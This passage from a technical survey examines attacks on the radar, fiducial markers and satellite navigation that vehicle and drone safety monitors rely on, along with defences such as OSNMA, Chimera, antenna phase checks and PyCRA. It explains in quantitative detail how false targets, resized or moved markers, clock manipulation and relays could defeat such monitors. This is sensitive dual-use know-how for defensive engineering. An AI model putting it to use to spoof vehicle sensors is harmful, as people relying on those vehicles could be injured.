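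The reflector cannot change the direction of the echo, so the false target always lies on the line from the radar to the attacker. Direction matters to a monitor that brakes only for objects in the vehicle's own lane. *Angular Exploitation of FMCW Radars in Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Zhou and Yan, 2025) describes a simulated attack that injects false objects at chosen angles as well as distances. The average errors were 0.45 metres in distance and 2.67 degrees in angle. At 20 metres, the angular error shifts the false object sideways by 0.9 metres, which is usually small enough to keep it in the intended lane. At 50 metres, the shift is 2.3 metres, and the object could easily appear in the next lane.

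### Engineered surfaces

Some attacks need no transmitter because they use a passive surface whose pattern of small structures changes how it reflects radio waves. *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (2025) describes one such attack, MetaWave, which uses inexpensive tags to create false objects or hide real ones. In 20 environments, the attack achieved accuracies of 97% for distance, 96% for angle and 91% for speed. These percentages measure how often the manipulation worked, so they can't be compared directly with errors in metres.

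A passive tag is easy to leave beside a road, but it is less flexible than an electronic reflector. Hunt and colleagues note that an attacker has to design each tag for a particular goal, radar configuration and environment, and can't change the false position during the attack.

Surfaces that alter radar echoes also have legitimate uses. *Optically Transparent Meta-Grating Embedded in Rear Windshields for Automotive Radar Detection* (2026) presents fine, transparent wire patterns that make a car easier to detect. The paper extrapolates from tests with a commercial radar module that a full rear windshield could reflect as strongly as an ideal target of 1,000 square metres, whereas interference studies commonly assume 10 square metres for a car. Echo strength is therefore a poor guide to an object's size, and a monitor that ignored weak echoes as harmless could miss a dangerous object or react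 to a harmless one.

Programmable surfaces can change their reflections over time. In *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (November 2026), Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues used one to reproduce recordings of real events, such as a person's movements, in the signals that Wi-Fi devices use to sense a room. When the attacker could not observe the victim's signals directly and relied on a separate antenna, a classifier trained only on genuine recordings still identified the intended activity in 58% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. The sensing devices were fixed and the rooms otherwise still, so the result does not carry over directly to vehicle radar.

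### Interference from other cars

Ordinary traffic can produce some of the same effects without an attacker. In *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars*, Bazzi, Miccoli and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of interference. Radars with different chirps raise each other's noise floor, the background level that an echo has to exceed, while radars with similar chirps can produce false targets. They do not consider interference critical today, but they expect radars with similar chirps to meet often as more cars carry radar, because manufacturers use a limited number of configurations.

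General Motors engineers exposed test radars to interference from as many as 30 others (Longman, Mardiks and colleagues, *Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources*, 2026). In a shielded chamber, 5, 15 and 30 interfering radars raised one radar's noise floor by 2.5, 5 and 8 decibels respectively. Outdoors, 30 radars cut another radar's maximum detection range from 200 metres to 80. A test echo weakened most when the team switched on the last ten interfering radars, whose chirps resembled those of the radar being tested.

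Under interference, a radar with a fixed detection threshold reported many false objects because the noise rose above the threshold. A radar with an adaptive threshold reported no such false objects but missed real ones with weak echoes. In an emergency-braking monitor, the same interference would tend to cause false triggers with the first design and missed triggers with the second.

A monitor often can't tell whether a jammer or a line of traffic has raised the noise, but it can respond safely without knowing. Because an echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, a noise increase of *N* decibels reduces the detection range *R* to

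*R* × 10^(−*N*/40).

If a radar can normally detect a pedestrian at up to 50 metres, an 8-decibel increase in noise reduces that range to about 32 metres. With the same brakes, delay and margin, the highest speed at which the car can stop in time falls from about 91 km/h to 71 km/h. A monitor could lower its speed limit accordingly, as Perception Simplex does in fog, but this would not protect against MadRadar's hiding attack, which adds noise only around the target.

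False targets caused by other vehicles' radars are harder to distinguish from an attack. Most should be brief, because the clocks of unrelated radars drift apart and their chirps soon stop lining up. A monitor could wait for several consistent frames before braking, but an attacker can supply consistent frames, and waiting also delays the response to a real obstacle. At 15 metres per second, waiting 0.1 seconds uses up 1.5 metres of a 2-metre margin.

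### Randomised chirps

Radars can reduce interference by changing frequency at random, either for each frame or for each chirp. In simulations by Bazzi and colleagues, changing it for every chirp worked best if the radars had enough bandwidth. Miccoli, Todisco and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies*, found the same on a simulated six-lane highway with 150 vehicles per kilometre. With little bandwidth, changing frequency for every chirp was the worst method for forward-facing radars, probably because almost every frame lost too many chirps. They also say that arbitrary frequency changes between chirps are difficult to build and that radars now on sale probably keep a fixed frequency.

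An alternative is to coordinate the radars. In simulations by Longman and colleagues, the most effective method gave each radar its own slots in time and frequency. This method needs a shared clock, which could come from satellite navigation (GNSS). Radar would then partly depend on GNSS, so a GNSS jammer might disrupt both sensors.

Randomisation works best against an attacker who has to imitate chirps before receiving them. Ordean and Garcia believe that random starting frequencies would make their attack impossible if manufacturers could get them to work in practice. Hunt and colleagues tested a simpler version on their 1.5 GHz prototype, varying the start time of each frame by up to about 3 microseconds. One microsecond displaces a false target by 150 metres, so the attacker could no longer place one precisely. However, MadRadar then detected the randomisation and spread its interference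 across about 1,000 metres of range, which stopped the victim from detecting the real car.

Random starting times and frequencies do little against a reflector, because it returns whatever chirp it receives. Pausing the transmitter, a simple challenge–response test, fails because the reflection stops as well.

Changing the slope is more promising. A frequency shift *f* displaces the target by *cf*/(2*S*) at slope *S*, so a 1 MHz shift moves it by 5 metres at 30 MHz per microsecond but by 7.5 metres at 20. A radar could therefore alternate between slopes and reject targets that jump, since a real object's apparent distance would not change with the slope. Vennam and colleagues acknowledge that changing the settings faster than their device can measure them would defeat the attack, but say this would require much more complex processing. Even such rapid changes would not expose a reflector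 that only delays the signal, because a delay adds the same apparent distance at every slope. Such a reflector could only make a target appear farther away.

### Effects on an emergency-braking monitor

A monitor that uses radar can apply the earlier braking rule with the closing speed *u* in place of the car's own speed:

*d* ≤ *u*²/(2*a*) + *uτ* + *m*.

This allows for traffic ahead that is moving steadily. The table shows results for a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 15 metres per second, assuming that the false reading replaces the true one. The braking strength, delay and margin are the same as before.

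| Radar reading | When the monitor triggers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 20 m from the obstacle | stops 2 m short |
| distance 5 m too long | 15 m from the obstacle | hits it at 24 km/h |
| closing speed 5 m/s instead of 15 | 4.7 m from the obstacle | hits it at 51 km/h |
| obstacle detected only within 10 m, because of noise | 10 m from the obstacle | hits it at 39 km/h |
| obstacle hidden | never | hits it at 54 km/h |
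| stationary false target on an empty road | 20 m from the false target | brakes for nothing |

The false speed is nearly as bad as a hidden obstacle, even though the distance is correct. In the 77 GHz example, a frequency shift of about 5 kHz would cause it. A monitor can check for this error by also calculating the speed from the change in distance between frames. If the radar reports a closing speed of 5 metres per second while the distance shrinks by 15 metres per second, at least one measurement is wrong. To pass this check, the attacker has to falsify both values consistently, which Vennam and colleagues managed in their tests.

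Missed triggers are harder to cause than the table suggests, because a real obstacle usually still returns its own echo. A monitor that considers every detection in its path, not just the strongest, would brake for that echo unless the attacker also hid it. The monitor would still be vulnerable to false triggers, because an attacker can add a false target closer to the car without hiding the real echo.

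The monitor could also ignore the reported speed and treat every object as stationary. A false speed would then have no effect, but normal driving would become impossible. A car following another at 90 km/h with a gap of 40 metres would brake immediately, because the rule requires 49 metres for a stationary obstacle.

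## Fiducial markers: copied, moved and altered patterns

Drones use fiducial markers to land, and warehouse robots use them to find their own position. An attacker can falsify the position a camera computes from a marker by printing a copy or moving the original.

### From a square to a position

AprilTag and ArUco are the most popular marker systems, according to *Investigation of ArUco Marker Placement for Planar Indoor Localization* (2025). Both put a grid of black and white cells inside a square frame. Garrido and Panov, in *Detection of ArUco Markers*, describe how OpenCV, a free computer-vision library, reads an ArUco marker:

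1. The software turns the image black and white, traces the outlines and keeps those that are roughly square.
2. It straightens each square, divides it into cells and counts the black and white pixels in each cell.
3. It looks up the resulting code in a dictionary, the list of codes that the application accepts, and corrects a few wrong cells if necessary.
4. It computes the camera's position and orientation from the marker's four corners, using the camera's focal length and the marker's true width.

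Olson's 2011 paper *AprilTag* describes a detector that is deliberately permissive when searching for squares. It finds many false candidates and relies on the tags' coding system to reject them. Olson also excluded simple patterns, such as solid black, because they often occur in ordinary scenes.

One AprilTag dictionary has 587 codes of 36 cells each, and any two codes differ in at least 11 cells, according to OpenCV's *ArUco markers and boards detection for robust camera pose estimation*. If dirt or blur changes five cells, the pattern is still closer to the original code than to any other, so the software can correct it. But correcting up to five cells also raises the chance that a random pattern matches a code in some rotation, from about one in 29 million to one in 66.

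A fiducial marker's code guards against accidental errors but contains no secret. According to the instructions in ROS Index's *apriltag repository*, users should enlarge and print the public images, and a copy is as valid as the original. A digital signature in the pattern would not change this, because the copy would include the signature.

An attacker can also turn one marker into another by changing individual cells. In the 36-cell dictionary, this takes at least six changes if the software corrects up to five wrong cells. OpenCV's largest 16-cell dictionary, with 1,000 codes, contains pairs that differ in only two cells. Garrido and Panov recommend the smallest dictionary that fits the application. That helps against dirt and blur, but does little to stop an attacker who can paste a new marker over the old one.

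### A copy of the wrong size

The corners show a marker's shape, but the software cannot tell a small marker nearby from a large one farther away. The user has to supply the true width. For a camera that faces the marker squarely, the distance is

*d* = *fW*/*w*,

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *W* is the expected width in metres and *w* is the width of the image in pixels.

If the camera's focal length is 800 pixels and the monitor expects a marker 0.20 metres wide, it computes a distance of 4 metres from an image 40 pixels wide. A copy 0.10 metres wide produces the same image at 2 metres, so the monitor computes double the true distance. This factor is the same in every frame, so the error grows in proportion to the distance.

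Suppose a warehouse robot drives at 2 metres per second towards a wall with a marker on it. It brakes at 2 m/s², with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a margin of 0.2 metres, so its monitor should trigger 1.6 metres from the wall. The effect of a false marker width depends on how the monitor gets the robot's speed. If it calculates speed from the change in distance to the marker, the speed will be wrong by the same factor as the distance.

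| Width of marker on the wall | True distance at trigger, speed from wheels | True distance at trigger, speed from marker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 0.8 m, hits the wall at 1.5 m/s | 2.5 m, stops early |
| 0.20 m (genuine) | 1.6 m, stops 0.2 m short | 1.6 m, stops 0.2 m short |
| 0.40 m | 3.2 m, stops early | 1.3 m, hits the wall at 0.6 m/s |

A small copy therefore causes a missed trigger in one design and a false trigger in the other. The robot can detect a copy of the wrong size by comparing the change in its measured distance to the marker with the distance its wheels have travelled. If it drives half a metre towards the marker and the measured distance shrinks by one metre, the marker is half the expected width.

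Some systems avoid using the marker's width for navigation. *A Precision Drone Landing System using Visual and IR Fiducial Markers* (Springer, Guðmundsson and Kyas, 2024) describes a drone that steered mainly by the direction to its landing pad and landed with an average error of 0.19 metres. A copy of the wrong size would not change that direction, but the drone commits to landing once the marker looks large enough in the image. An oversized copy could therefore make it commit too high, after which it descends without correcting its course.

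A newer design makes a marker's width harder to determine. *Recursive ArUco Markers* (Muñoz-Salinas, Romero-Ramirez and Garrido-Jurado, 2026) describes a marker with small copies of itself inside its cells, so that a descending drone can still read a copy when the large marker no longer fits in the picture. Every copy has the same identity, whatever its size. This makes it easy to assign each drone its own landing pad, but the software can no longer determine which width to use from the identity alone.

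### Moved, duplicated and hidden markers

A genuine marker in the wrong place has the right code and size, so it passes the wheel test. If a vehicle uses markers to find its own position, moving one by 3 metres shifts the computed position by 3 metres in the opposite direction. Moving a marker 3 metres towards a geofence's boundary therefore makes a drone appear 3 metres farther inside than it is.

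If the software uses a marker's orientation to calculate the vehicle's position, turning the marker by 10 degrees shifts the calculated position of a vehicle 5 metres away by about 0.9 metres. With a landing pad, a drone still measures its position relative to the marker correctly but lands in the wrong place.

If a copied marker and the original are both in view, OpenCV lists the same ID twice and leaves the application to handle the conflict. A monitor should treat a repeated ID as a fault, because the nearer or clearer marker could be the attacker's. This check fails if the attacker covers the original or places the copy where the vehicle will see it first.

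Covering a marker is the simplest attack. In simulations, Muñoz-Salinas and colleagues scattered black and white circles over the image. Detection of standard ArUco markers fell quickly once the circles covered 5–10% of it. The recursive design was still readable in every trial at 30%, where reading any one of its nested copies counted as a success. Random circles model dirt fairly well, but an attacker can cover the whole marker with a sheet of cardboard.

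Glare from a glossy surface can also hide a marker by making black cells look white or breaking the outline of the square. AprilTag adjusts its threshold between black and white across the marker, which helps with uneven light but can't recover cells where the camera's sensor has saturated.

The effect of a missing marker depends on what the marker is for. If it labels an obstacle, hiding it can keep the monitor from triggering, as removing lidar returns can. If it marks a landing pad, the vehicle needs a safe way to wait. When the drone flown by Springer and colleagues loses sight of its pad during descent, it zooms its camera out, climbs if necessary and searches again. When the pad was hidden temporarily, the drone found it again and landed, but a lasting cover would keep it searching until its battery ran low.

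### Orientation ambiguity

Markers can also give false positions when nobody has tampered with them. A flat marker can look almost the same from two angles, especially when it is small in the image, and the software may choose the wrong one. A camera 5 metres from a marker and 20 degrees to the right of its centre line is 1.7 metres to the right of that line. If the software chooses the wrong angle, it places the camera 1.7 metres to the left, an error of 3.4 metres.

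Springer and Kyas (2022), in *Evaluation of Orientation Ambiguity and Detection Rate in April Tag and WhyCode*, measured how often a marker's estimated orientation suddenly jumps. They moved a camera by hand in front of markers 30 centimetres wide, at distances of 1 to 3 metres, and counted the jumps in 33 videos. The estimate jumped in 2.6% of readings on average for the standard AprilTag design they tested, and in 16.1% for a version with fewer cells. The rates for three variants of WhyCode, a circular marker, ranged from 1.4% to 6.4%.

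The standard AprilTag produced 16 readings per second on a small onboard computer, so 2.6% corresponds to a jump about every 2.4 seconds. Springer and Kyas warn that such jumps can make a landing drone behave erratically. A monitor that reacted to every jump would often trigger falsely.

Orientation ambiguity and tampering usually look different over time. An ambiguous orientation tends to flip back and forth while the distance to the marker stays about the same, whereas a copied or moved marker gives a steady error. A filter that removes sudden jumps works well against ambiguity, but it does not remove the error from a false marker that was already there when the vehicle arrived. A monitor that needs only the marker's distance can ignore orientation.

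### Images altered to match the vehicle's motion

Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023), in *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, simulated a much more capable attacker. A quadcopter with a downward-facing camera followed an ArUco marker on a moving ground vehicle, and in a second task tried to land on the vehicle. The quadcopter also had GPS and inertial sensors. Two anomaly detectors checked the data, one with a statistical test on residuals and the other with a neural network.

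The attacker falsified the images and the other sensor data together. Suppose the drone has drifted a metre to the right. The attack subtracts that metre from the GPS position, adjusts the inertial data to match, and redraws the image with the marker where the camera would have seen it without the drift. It also resizes the marker to fit the false distance, and the marker's code remains valid.

The drift has to follow the drone's physics for the readings to stay consistent. The attack starts with a tiny error in the drone's sideways tilt and uses a model of its motion to calculate how that error grows. A constant tilt of 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees, accelerates a drone sideways at roughly 0.1 m/s², enough to move it 3 metres in 8 seconds. Each false reading agrees with the ones before it, so the residuals stay small.

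The drone drifted about 3 metres off course in the tracking task and 1 metre in the landing task before the ground vehicle left the camera's view. Over ten runs of each task, both detectors raised alarms about 1% of the time, the same as without an attack. An initial error ten times as large would have moved the drone faster, but it raised the detection rates to 26% and 55% in tracking and 55% and 79% in landing.

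Changing only the images was much easier to detect, because the GPS and inertial data still showed the real drift. In one of the two tasks, the statistical detector caught a deviation of 0.4 metres 79% of the time, and the neural network 42%. Both detected every deviation of 0.6 metres or more.

The full attack assumed that the attacker could read the drone's images and sensor data as they arrived and replace them before they reached the controller. Someone with a printed marker lacks that access and would have to keep moving and resizing the marker, spoof GPS to match, and falsify the inertial sensors. The experiment is good evidence that consistency checks can fail when an attacker controls every input, but weak evidence about tampering with physical markers. The image-only results are closer to that case and more encouraging, though a monitor that reads only the marker would have nothing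 to compare it with.

### Maps and groups of markers

A surveyed map records each marker's identity, position, orientation and width. A monitor can use it to reject a marker that appears far from its mapped position, as long as the monitor has another estimate of the vehicle's position. ArUco's software can also build a map while the vehicle moves, but a monitor should use a fixed map, because one that keeps updating could record a moved marker's new position as correct.

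The check can only be as strict as the other position estimate is accurate. In *Secure Encoded Instruction Graphs for End-to-End Data Validation in Autonomous Robots* (2020), a robot navigated an office using QR codes. Its position error reached 41 centimetres between codes, and it looked for a match to each code within a one-square-metre area around its estimated position. With that much tolerance, a code moved by 20 or 30 centimetres could probably pass.

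Using several markers in a fixed arrangement can reveal a change to one of them, because the corners of a marker that is the wrong size or in the wrong place no longer fit the arrangement. The group also keeps working when one marker is covered. However, a half-size copy of the whole group produces the same image at half the distance, and its markers still fit together. Markers on separate walls are harder to replace together than four on one board.

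Grouping markers does not always resolve orientation ambiguity either. The WhyCode variant that used several markers on one flat surface had a jump rate of 6.4%, slightly worse than the single marker's 5.6%. Springer and Kyas suggest that more markers or wider spacing might help.

### Markers that are harder to copy

Infrared markers are mainly meant for use in the dark. Springer and colleagues landed a drone at night on a heated AprilTag and on an unpowered one made of reflective material. An attacker with only a paper printout could not imitate either marker, but both used ordinary AprilTag codes, which anyone with suitable materials could reproduce.

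*Linking Physical Objects to Their Digital Twins via Fiducial Markers* (Schwartz, Geng and colleagues, 2021) proposed markers made of tiny liquid-crystal spheres. These reflect infrared or ultraviolet light with a particular polarisation, so a pair of cameras with different filters can separate them from the background. Up close, the randomly arranged spheres also produce a pattern that nobody can practically reproduce. From farther away, a camera can make out only the ordinary code, which someone could copy using the same material. The unique pattern could therefore help an inspector with a close-up camera, but probably not a drone on approach.

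Other designs change the marker or add a radio link. Li (2025), in *Adjustable AprilTags For Identity Secured Tasks*, considers a bus with an AprilTag on its roof that roadside cameras use to locate it. If the cameras detect two identical tags, the bus changes the tag on its electronic display and sends the cameras the new code. To stop an attacker from copying the change, the bus and cameras agree on exactly when the tag will change and be photographed. Li presents no experiments, and the method starts only when the cameras detect a conflict. Changing the code at regular intervals would also help when an attacker has covered the original tag.

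The patent *Electronic landing marker* describes a display that exchanges radio signals with a drone and then, at close range, shows it authentication symbols. In December 2025, Skysong Innovations' *Enhancing Urban UAV Operations with Multi-Dimensional Fiducial Markers* announced tamper-resistant markers from Arizona State University that need no power supply. The licensing notice mentions field tests but doesn't give the results or explain how the markers resist tampering.

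### Inspection and the lack of field tests

Unlike a false radio signal, a false marker stays where people can see it. Since a copy may have a perfect code, an inspector should also check the marker's width with a tape measure and its position against the map. Inspection is practical in a warehouse with controlled access but much less so on hundreds of public landing pads, and it shows only that a marker was correct when it was checked. Invisible markers, such as those in *Unveiling the Potential of iMarkers* (2025), make casual tampering less likely but harder for staff to notice.

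Cui, O'Brien and colleagues' patent *Drone marker and landing zone verification* describes a delivery system in which a remote server uses images to verify the landing pad marker's identity and location when the drone arrives. If the server uses a neural network to recognise the surroundings, the system again relies on learned perception, although a mistake that only delays a delivery may be acceptable.

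Physical tests of marker tampering are scarce, though researchers have tested other attacks on commercial drones in flight. In *FlyTrap* (2025), a patterned umbrella fooled learned tracking software and drew drones close enough to catch with a net gun. Similar flights with resized, moved or duplicated markers would show how often a real vehicle accepts them and whether its other sensors reveal the error in time. The size example follows from camera geometry, but its success rate against a complete monitoring system remains largely unmeasured.

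## Authenticating signals, and what a relay can still do

Cryptography can help protect signals and markers that anyone could otherwise copy, but how much it helps depends on which properties it verifies. A monitor that trusts a measurement relies on four claims about the signal: the expected source made it (origin), nobody has changed it (integrity), it is new (freshness), and it came directly from the expected place (path). A relay preserves origin and integrity but changes the path, and if it holds the signal for long enough, the signal is no longer fresh.

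### Origin and integrity: Galileo's signed data

The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Receiver Guidelines* (2024) describe how a receiver can confirm that navigation data came from Galileo and that nobody has modified them. OSNMA has very little room in the signal. A participating satellite sends 40 extra bits every 2 seconds (Fernandez Hernandez, *Galileo OSNMA*, 2025). Over 30 seconds, 480 of these bits are available for protecting the data, fewer than the 512 that a typical digital signature takes.

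Galileo's operators therefore sign only the starting point of a chain of keys. They protect the navigation data with tags, which are short codes computed from the data and a secret key. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, describe the usual sequence:

1. For 30 seconds, the satellite broadcasts its orbit and clock data.
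2. Over the next 30 seconds, it broadcasts a 40-bit tag computed from those data, the time, the satellite's number and a key that is still secret.
3. Over the following 30 seconds, it broadcasts the key.
4. The receiver checks the key, computes the tag for itself and compares the two tags. If they match, it marks the data as authentic.

The receiver can authenticate the data about a minute after receiving all of it. Someone who guessed a tag at random would be right about once in a trillion attempts.

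To check the key, the receiver uses a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The operators start with a random secret key and calculate each earlier key from the one after it:

*Kᵢ* = hash(*Kᵢ₊₁*).

They sign the last result, *K*₀, and then release the keys in reverse order. A receiver that gets *K*₅ can hash it five times and compare the result with *K*₀, but an attacker who has *K*₅ cannot work out *K*₆. All the satellites share one chain, and a satellite that carries OSNMA can also send tags for data from one that doesn't.

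Once a key is public, anyone can use it to compute valid tags for false data. The receiver must therefore be sure that a tag arrived before its key became public. It compares the time in the Galileo signal with its own clock and rejects the signal if the two differ by more than a set limit, typically 30 seconds. Even a clock that gains or loses a second a day can run for a month without correction. Some tags use a key that becomes public after 330 seconds, which suits receivers with less accurate clocks.

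OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025. Since December 2025, newly registered trucks and buses in the European Union that need a smart tachograph, which records driving times, have had to use one that supports OSNMA, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Manufacturers such as Septentrio and u-blox sell receivers that support it, and one chip maker has built it into hardware for wearables and asset trackers. Airliners don't benefit yet because they use only GPS.

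Signed data would help with one problem aircraft have had after leaving a spoofing area. A receiver that accepted only authenticated orbits could not store false ones and then fail an hour later when it used them. The Galileo programme plans to extend OSNMA to GPS navigation data, which would give the same protection to receivers that use both systems.

The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) permits OSNMA's use only for purposes that have no effect on human safety, unless certified or legally approved systems complement it. The Galileo programme does not plan to certify receivers, so the quality of the checks depends on each manufacturer. A monitor that protects people could use OSNMA as an extra check, but its designers could not base a safety case on the service alone.

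### Freshness depends on the receiver's clock

Wang and colleagues attacked OSNMA through its time requirement, without breaking the cryptography. The receiver compares its own clock with the time in the satellite signal, and an attacker who can falsify both can make them agree. Many receivers set their clocks from a computer or an internet time server, often over an unauthenticated connection.

The team replayed recorded signals to a commercial Septentrio receiver, which did not start authentication when the recording was more than 30 seconds old. When the team also falsified the time server's response, the receiver accepted a recording about 150 seconds old. Its status display showed a difference of only 0.061 seconds between its clock and the Galileo signal. A u-blox receiver accepted a recording more than two days old.

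A replayed signal can only reproduce the location where it was recorded. Once Wang and colleagues controlled the clock, they could also forge signals for any location, because old keys are public and give valid tags for invented data. They made the u-blox receiver report four locations of their choice, at dates between 2023 and 2026, and it reported the data as authenticated each time. In another test, they forged signals in two frequency bands for an hour and fooled software receivers that compare the bands. The laboratory equipment worked reliably only within about 4 metres, though the team expects stronger equipment to reach farther.

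These attacks are easier to prevent than ordinary spoofing. The forged signals always carry a past time, so a receiver can reject large backward jumps in its clock. It can also use an authenticated time service and turn OSNMA off when it has no trusted time source. Wang and colleagues also suggest using different keys for different regions, so that a public key from one region would not help an attacker forge a position in another.

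### Why signed data do not authenticate arrival time

A receiver computes its position from the signals' data and arrival times, but OSNMA's tags authenticate only the data. Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptography Is Not Enough*, built a relay that exploits this gap. It received live satellite signals near the victim, separated them by their public codes, delayed each signal by a chosen amount and retransmitted them with the same data.

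In the earlier example with four satellites, moving the computed position 100 metres east required adding up to 173 metres to the signals' path lengths, a delay of up to 0.58 microseconds. OSNMA's time limit of 30 seconds is about 50 million times as long. The relay's own processing added about 24 milliseconds, in which light travels 7,200 kilometres, but this delay was the same for every satellite, so it appeared in the victim receiver's solution as a clock error.

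The team made receivers report false positions as far as 4,000 kilometres away. They also made one receiver report a 2.43-kilometre journey at walking pace. Most of the tests used GPS, and the receivers did not check signatures, which commercial models could not yet do. The result should still apply to signed data, because the relay left the data unchanged. The team compared 300 bits at both ends and found them identical.

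A receiver with a steady clock could detect this relay by noticing the 24-millisecond jump. A quartz clock that drifts by one part in a million is wrong by only 3.6 milliseconds after an hour without satellites. But a relay that amplifies the radio signal without decoding it can be thousands of times faster, and its delay would be too small to distinguish from the clock's normal error.

Making a signal arrive early is harder. Wang and colleagues describe an attack in which the relay guesses each bit from its first part and starts sending before it has received the rest. Tags and keys are unpredictable, so some guesses are wrong, and the errors can cause authentication to fail. OSNMA therefore gives the arrival time some protection, but only against shortened paths.

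### Authenticating the ranging code

Satellite operators can protect the arrival time itself by hiding secret values in the ranging code, the sequence that a receiver lines up to measure distance. Chimera, a design for GPS, replaces parts of the public code with these secret values, called markers. *Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Fast Channel Chimera Marker Key Package* (Cole and Shah, 2026) describes how the receiver records the incoming signal, gets the key a little later, calculates where the markers should be, and looks for them in the recording. A forger who transmitted before the key came out could not have included them.

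Chimera can deliver its keys in two ways. The slow channel uses the satellite signal itself and takes about three minutes. The fast channel sends keys over a network connection, each covering 1.5 or 6 seconds of signal.

The difference matters if an attacker accelerates the false position away from the true one at 0.5 m/s², the rate in Tippenhauer and colleagues' tests. After 6 seconds the error is still within a geofence's 10-metre margin, but after three minutes it is 8.1 kilometres. A monitor that used the slow channel would detect the attack long after the drone had crossed the geofence.

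Galileo is preparing a similar service, the Signal Authentication Service, which encrypts one ranging code and publishes pieces of it in files that receivers can open only with OSNMA keys released later. Internal tests began in December 2025, and the programme aimed to encrypt the code on nearly all its satellites by the end of 2026, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*.

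| Service | What a receiver can authenticate | Wait | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSNMA | orbit and time data | about a minute | operational since July 2025 |
| Galileo Signal Authentication Service | one ranging code | until the next OSNMA key, every 30 seconds | in testing |
| Chimera, slow channel | ranging code and data | about 3 minutes | satellite experiment |
| Chimera, fast channel | ranging code | a few seconds | satellite experiment |

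The United States put Chimera on NTS-3, an experimental satellite launched into orbit on 12 August 2025 (Scott (2025), in *Four Pillars of Modernization*), but it remains a proposal for GPS itself. *DOT Liaisons to the GPS Enterprise* (Hansen and Skalski (2026)), presented in April 2026, describes the US Department of Transportation's requirements and strategy for civil authentication but gives no date for a service. The plan would authenticate ranging on three newer civil signals. Receivers that use only the old L1 C/A signal, which the United States Space Force (2026) lists as the current fully operational one, would get authenticated data but not authenticated ranging.

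Markers prove that the ranging code came from the satellite, but a relay that passes on the whole signal passes on the markers too. The markers make it harder to delay some satellites' signals and not others. Motallebighomi and colleagues built a relay that separated the satellites by their public codes and generated clean copies of their signals. With unknown markers in the code, the relay would have to separate the satellites some other way, for example with directional antennas, which is expensive but possible for a well-equipped attacker.

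### Checking where a signal comes from

Cryptography alone cannot establish the path, but geometry can help. Genuine satellite signals come from all over the sky, while a spoofer or relay usually sends its signals from one antenna. A receiver with two or more antennas can tell the difference by comparing the phase of each signal. For two antennas a distance *b* apart, a signal of wavelength *λ* that arrives at an angle *θ* from straight ahead has a phase difference of

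*Δφ* = 360° × *b* sin *θ*/*λ*.

The wavelength of the main civilian GPS signal is 19 centimetres. If two antennas are half a wavelength apart, satellites at 0, 30 and 60 degrees give phase differences of 0, 90 and 156 degrees. False signals from a single transmitter at 30 degrees all give a phase difference of 90 degrees, whichever satellites they imitate. Because phase measurements can detect path differences of a few centimetres, the antennas can fit on a small drone, whereas the earlier test used receivers at opposite ends of a ship.

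The test works against a relay as well as a forger, because it doesn't depend on the signal's content. Its main weakness is an attacker with several transmitters in different directions, and Motallebighomi and colleagues say more research is needed to establish whether such an attacker could imitate the right pattern. Buildings also cause errors, because genuine signals reflected off them arrive from the wrong direction. A monitor in a city would therefore have to tolerate some mismatches, so an attack that caused only a few could go undetected.

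Several antennas can also cancel signals from a chosen direction. An adaptive antenna does this by adjusting how it combines the signals from its elements. The United States used to control the export of such antennas as military equipment, and Hansen and Skalski report that removing them from the munitions list has opened a faster route to civilian use.

### Active sensors: withholding the pulse

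A lidar or radar sends out its own signal, so unlike a satellite receiver, it can check for spoofing by pausing transmission at a random moment and listening. Any signal it picks up during the pause must come from another source.

A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced this idea as PyCRA in 2015. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016) extended it in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*. The method is a form of challenge-response, in which one side sets an unpredictable task and the other must answer correctly. Here the challenge is the silence and the correct answer is no signal. An attacker who notices the silence will still stop late, because no equipment can react instantly.

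A real sensor's signal doesn't stop instantly either. In one of the team's examples, the attacker's signal took 2 milliseconds to fade, while the sensor's own signal took 15 times as long and could have hidden it. PyCRA therefore uses a model of the sensor to predict how the sensor's signal should fade. It subtracts the prediction from the measurement, averages the squares of these residuals, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. This detected the attacker even though the sensor's signal faded more slowly.

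Shoukry and colleagues tested PyCRA on magnetic sensors, like those that measure wheel speed for a car's anti-lock brakes, and on readers for radio tags. They expected it to work for lidar and radar too.

Shin, Son and colleagues (2016), in *Sampling Race*, found a weakness in how digital sensors listen. Such a sensor takes samples at intervals and doesn't measure anything in between. The attacker needs only to stop before the next sample:

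reaction time < sampling interval.

PyCRA's original tests used 200,000 samples per second, or one every 5 microseconds. A summary of KAIST's *Sampling Race* gives the attacker's reaction time as 2.8 microseconds, which leaves 2.2 microseconds to spare between samples. The KAIST team built PyCRA's check into a medical sensor that counts drops in an infusion pump, then bypassed the check with simple equipment. They concluded that no robust defence worked for active sensors in general.

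The sensor can respond by sampling faster. It would need about 360,000 samples per second to catch this attacker, and more to catch a quicker one. Starting the silence at a random moment between samples would also sometimes catch the attacker. If fewer than 2.8 microseconds remain before the next sample, the false signal is still present when the sensor measures. This would happen in 56% of challenges, assuming the sensor's own signal stops at once.

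For a lidar, the limit comes from the range. After the last pulse, genuine echoes keep arriving from distant objects, and the sensor has to wait for them before it can treat a return as hostile. If its maximum range is *R* and the attacker is at distance *r*, the attacker stays hidden with a reaction time below

2(*R* − *r*)/*c*.

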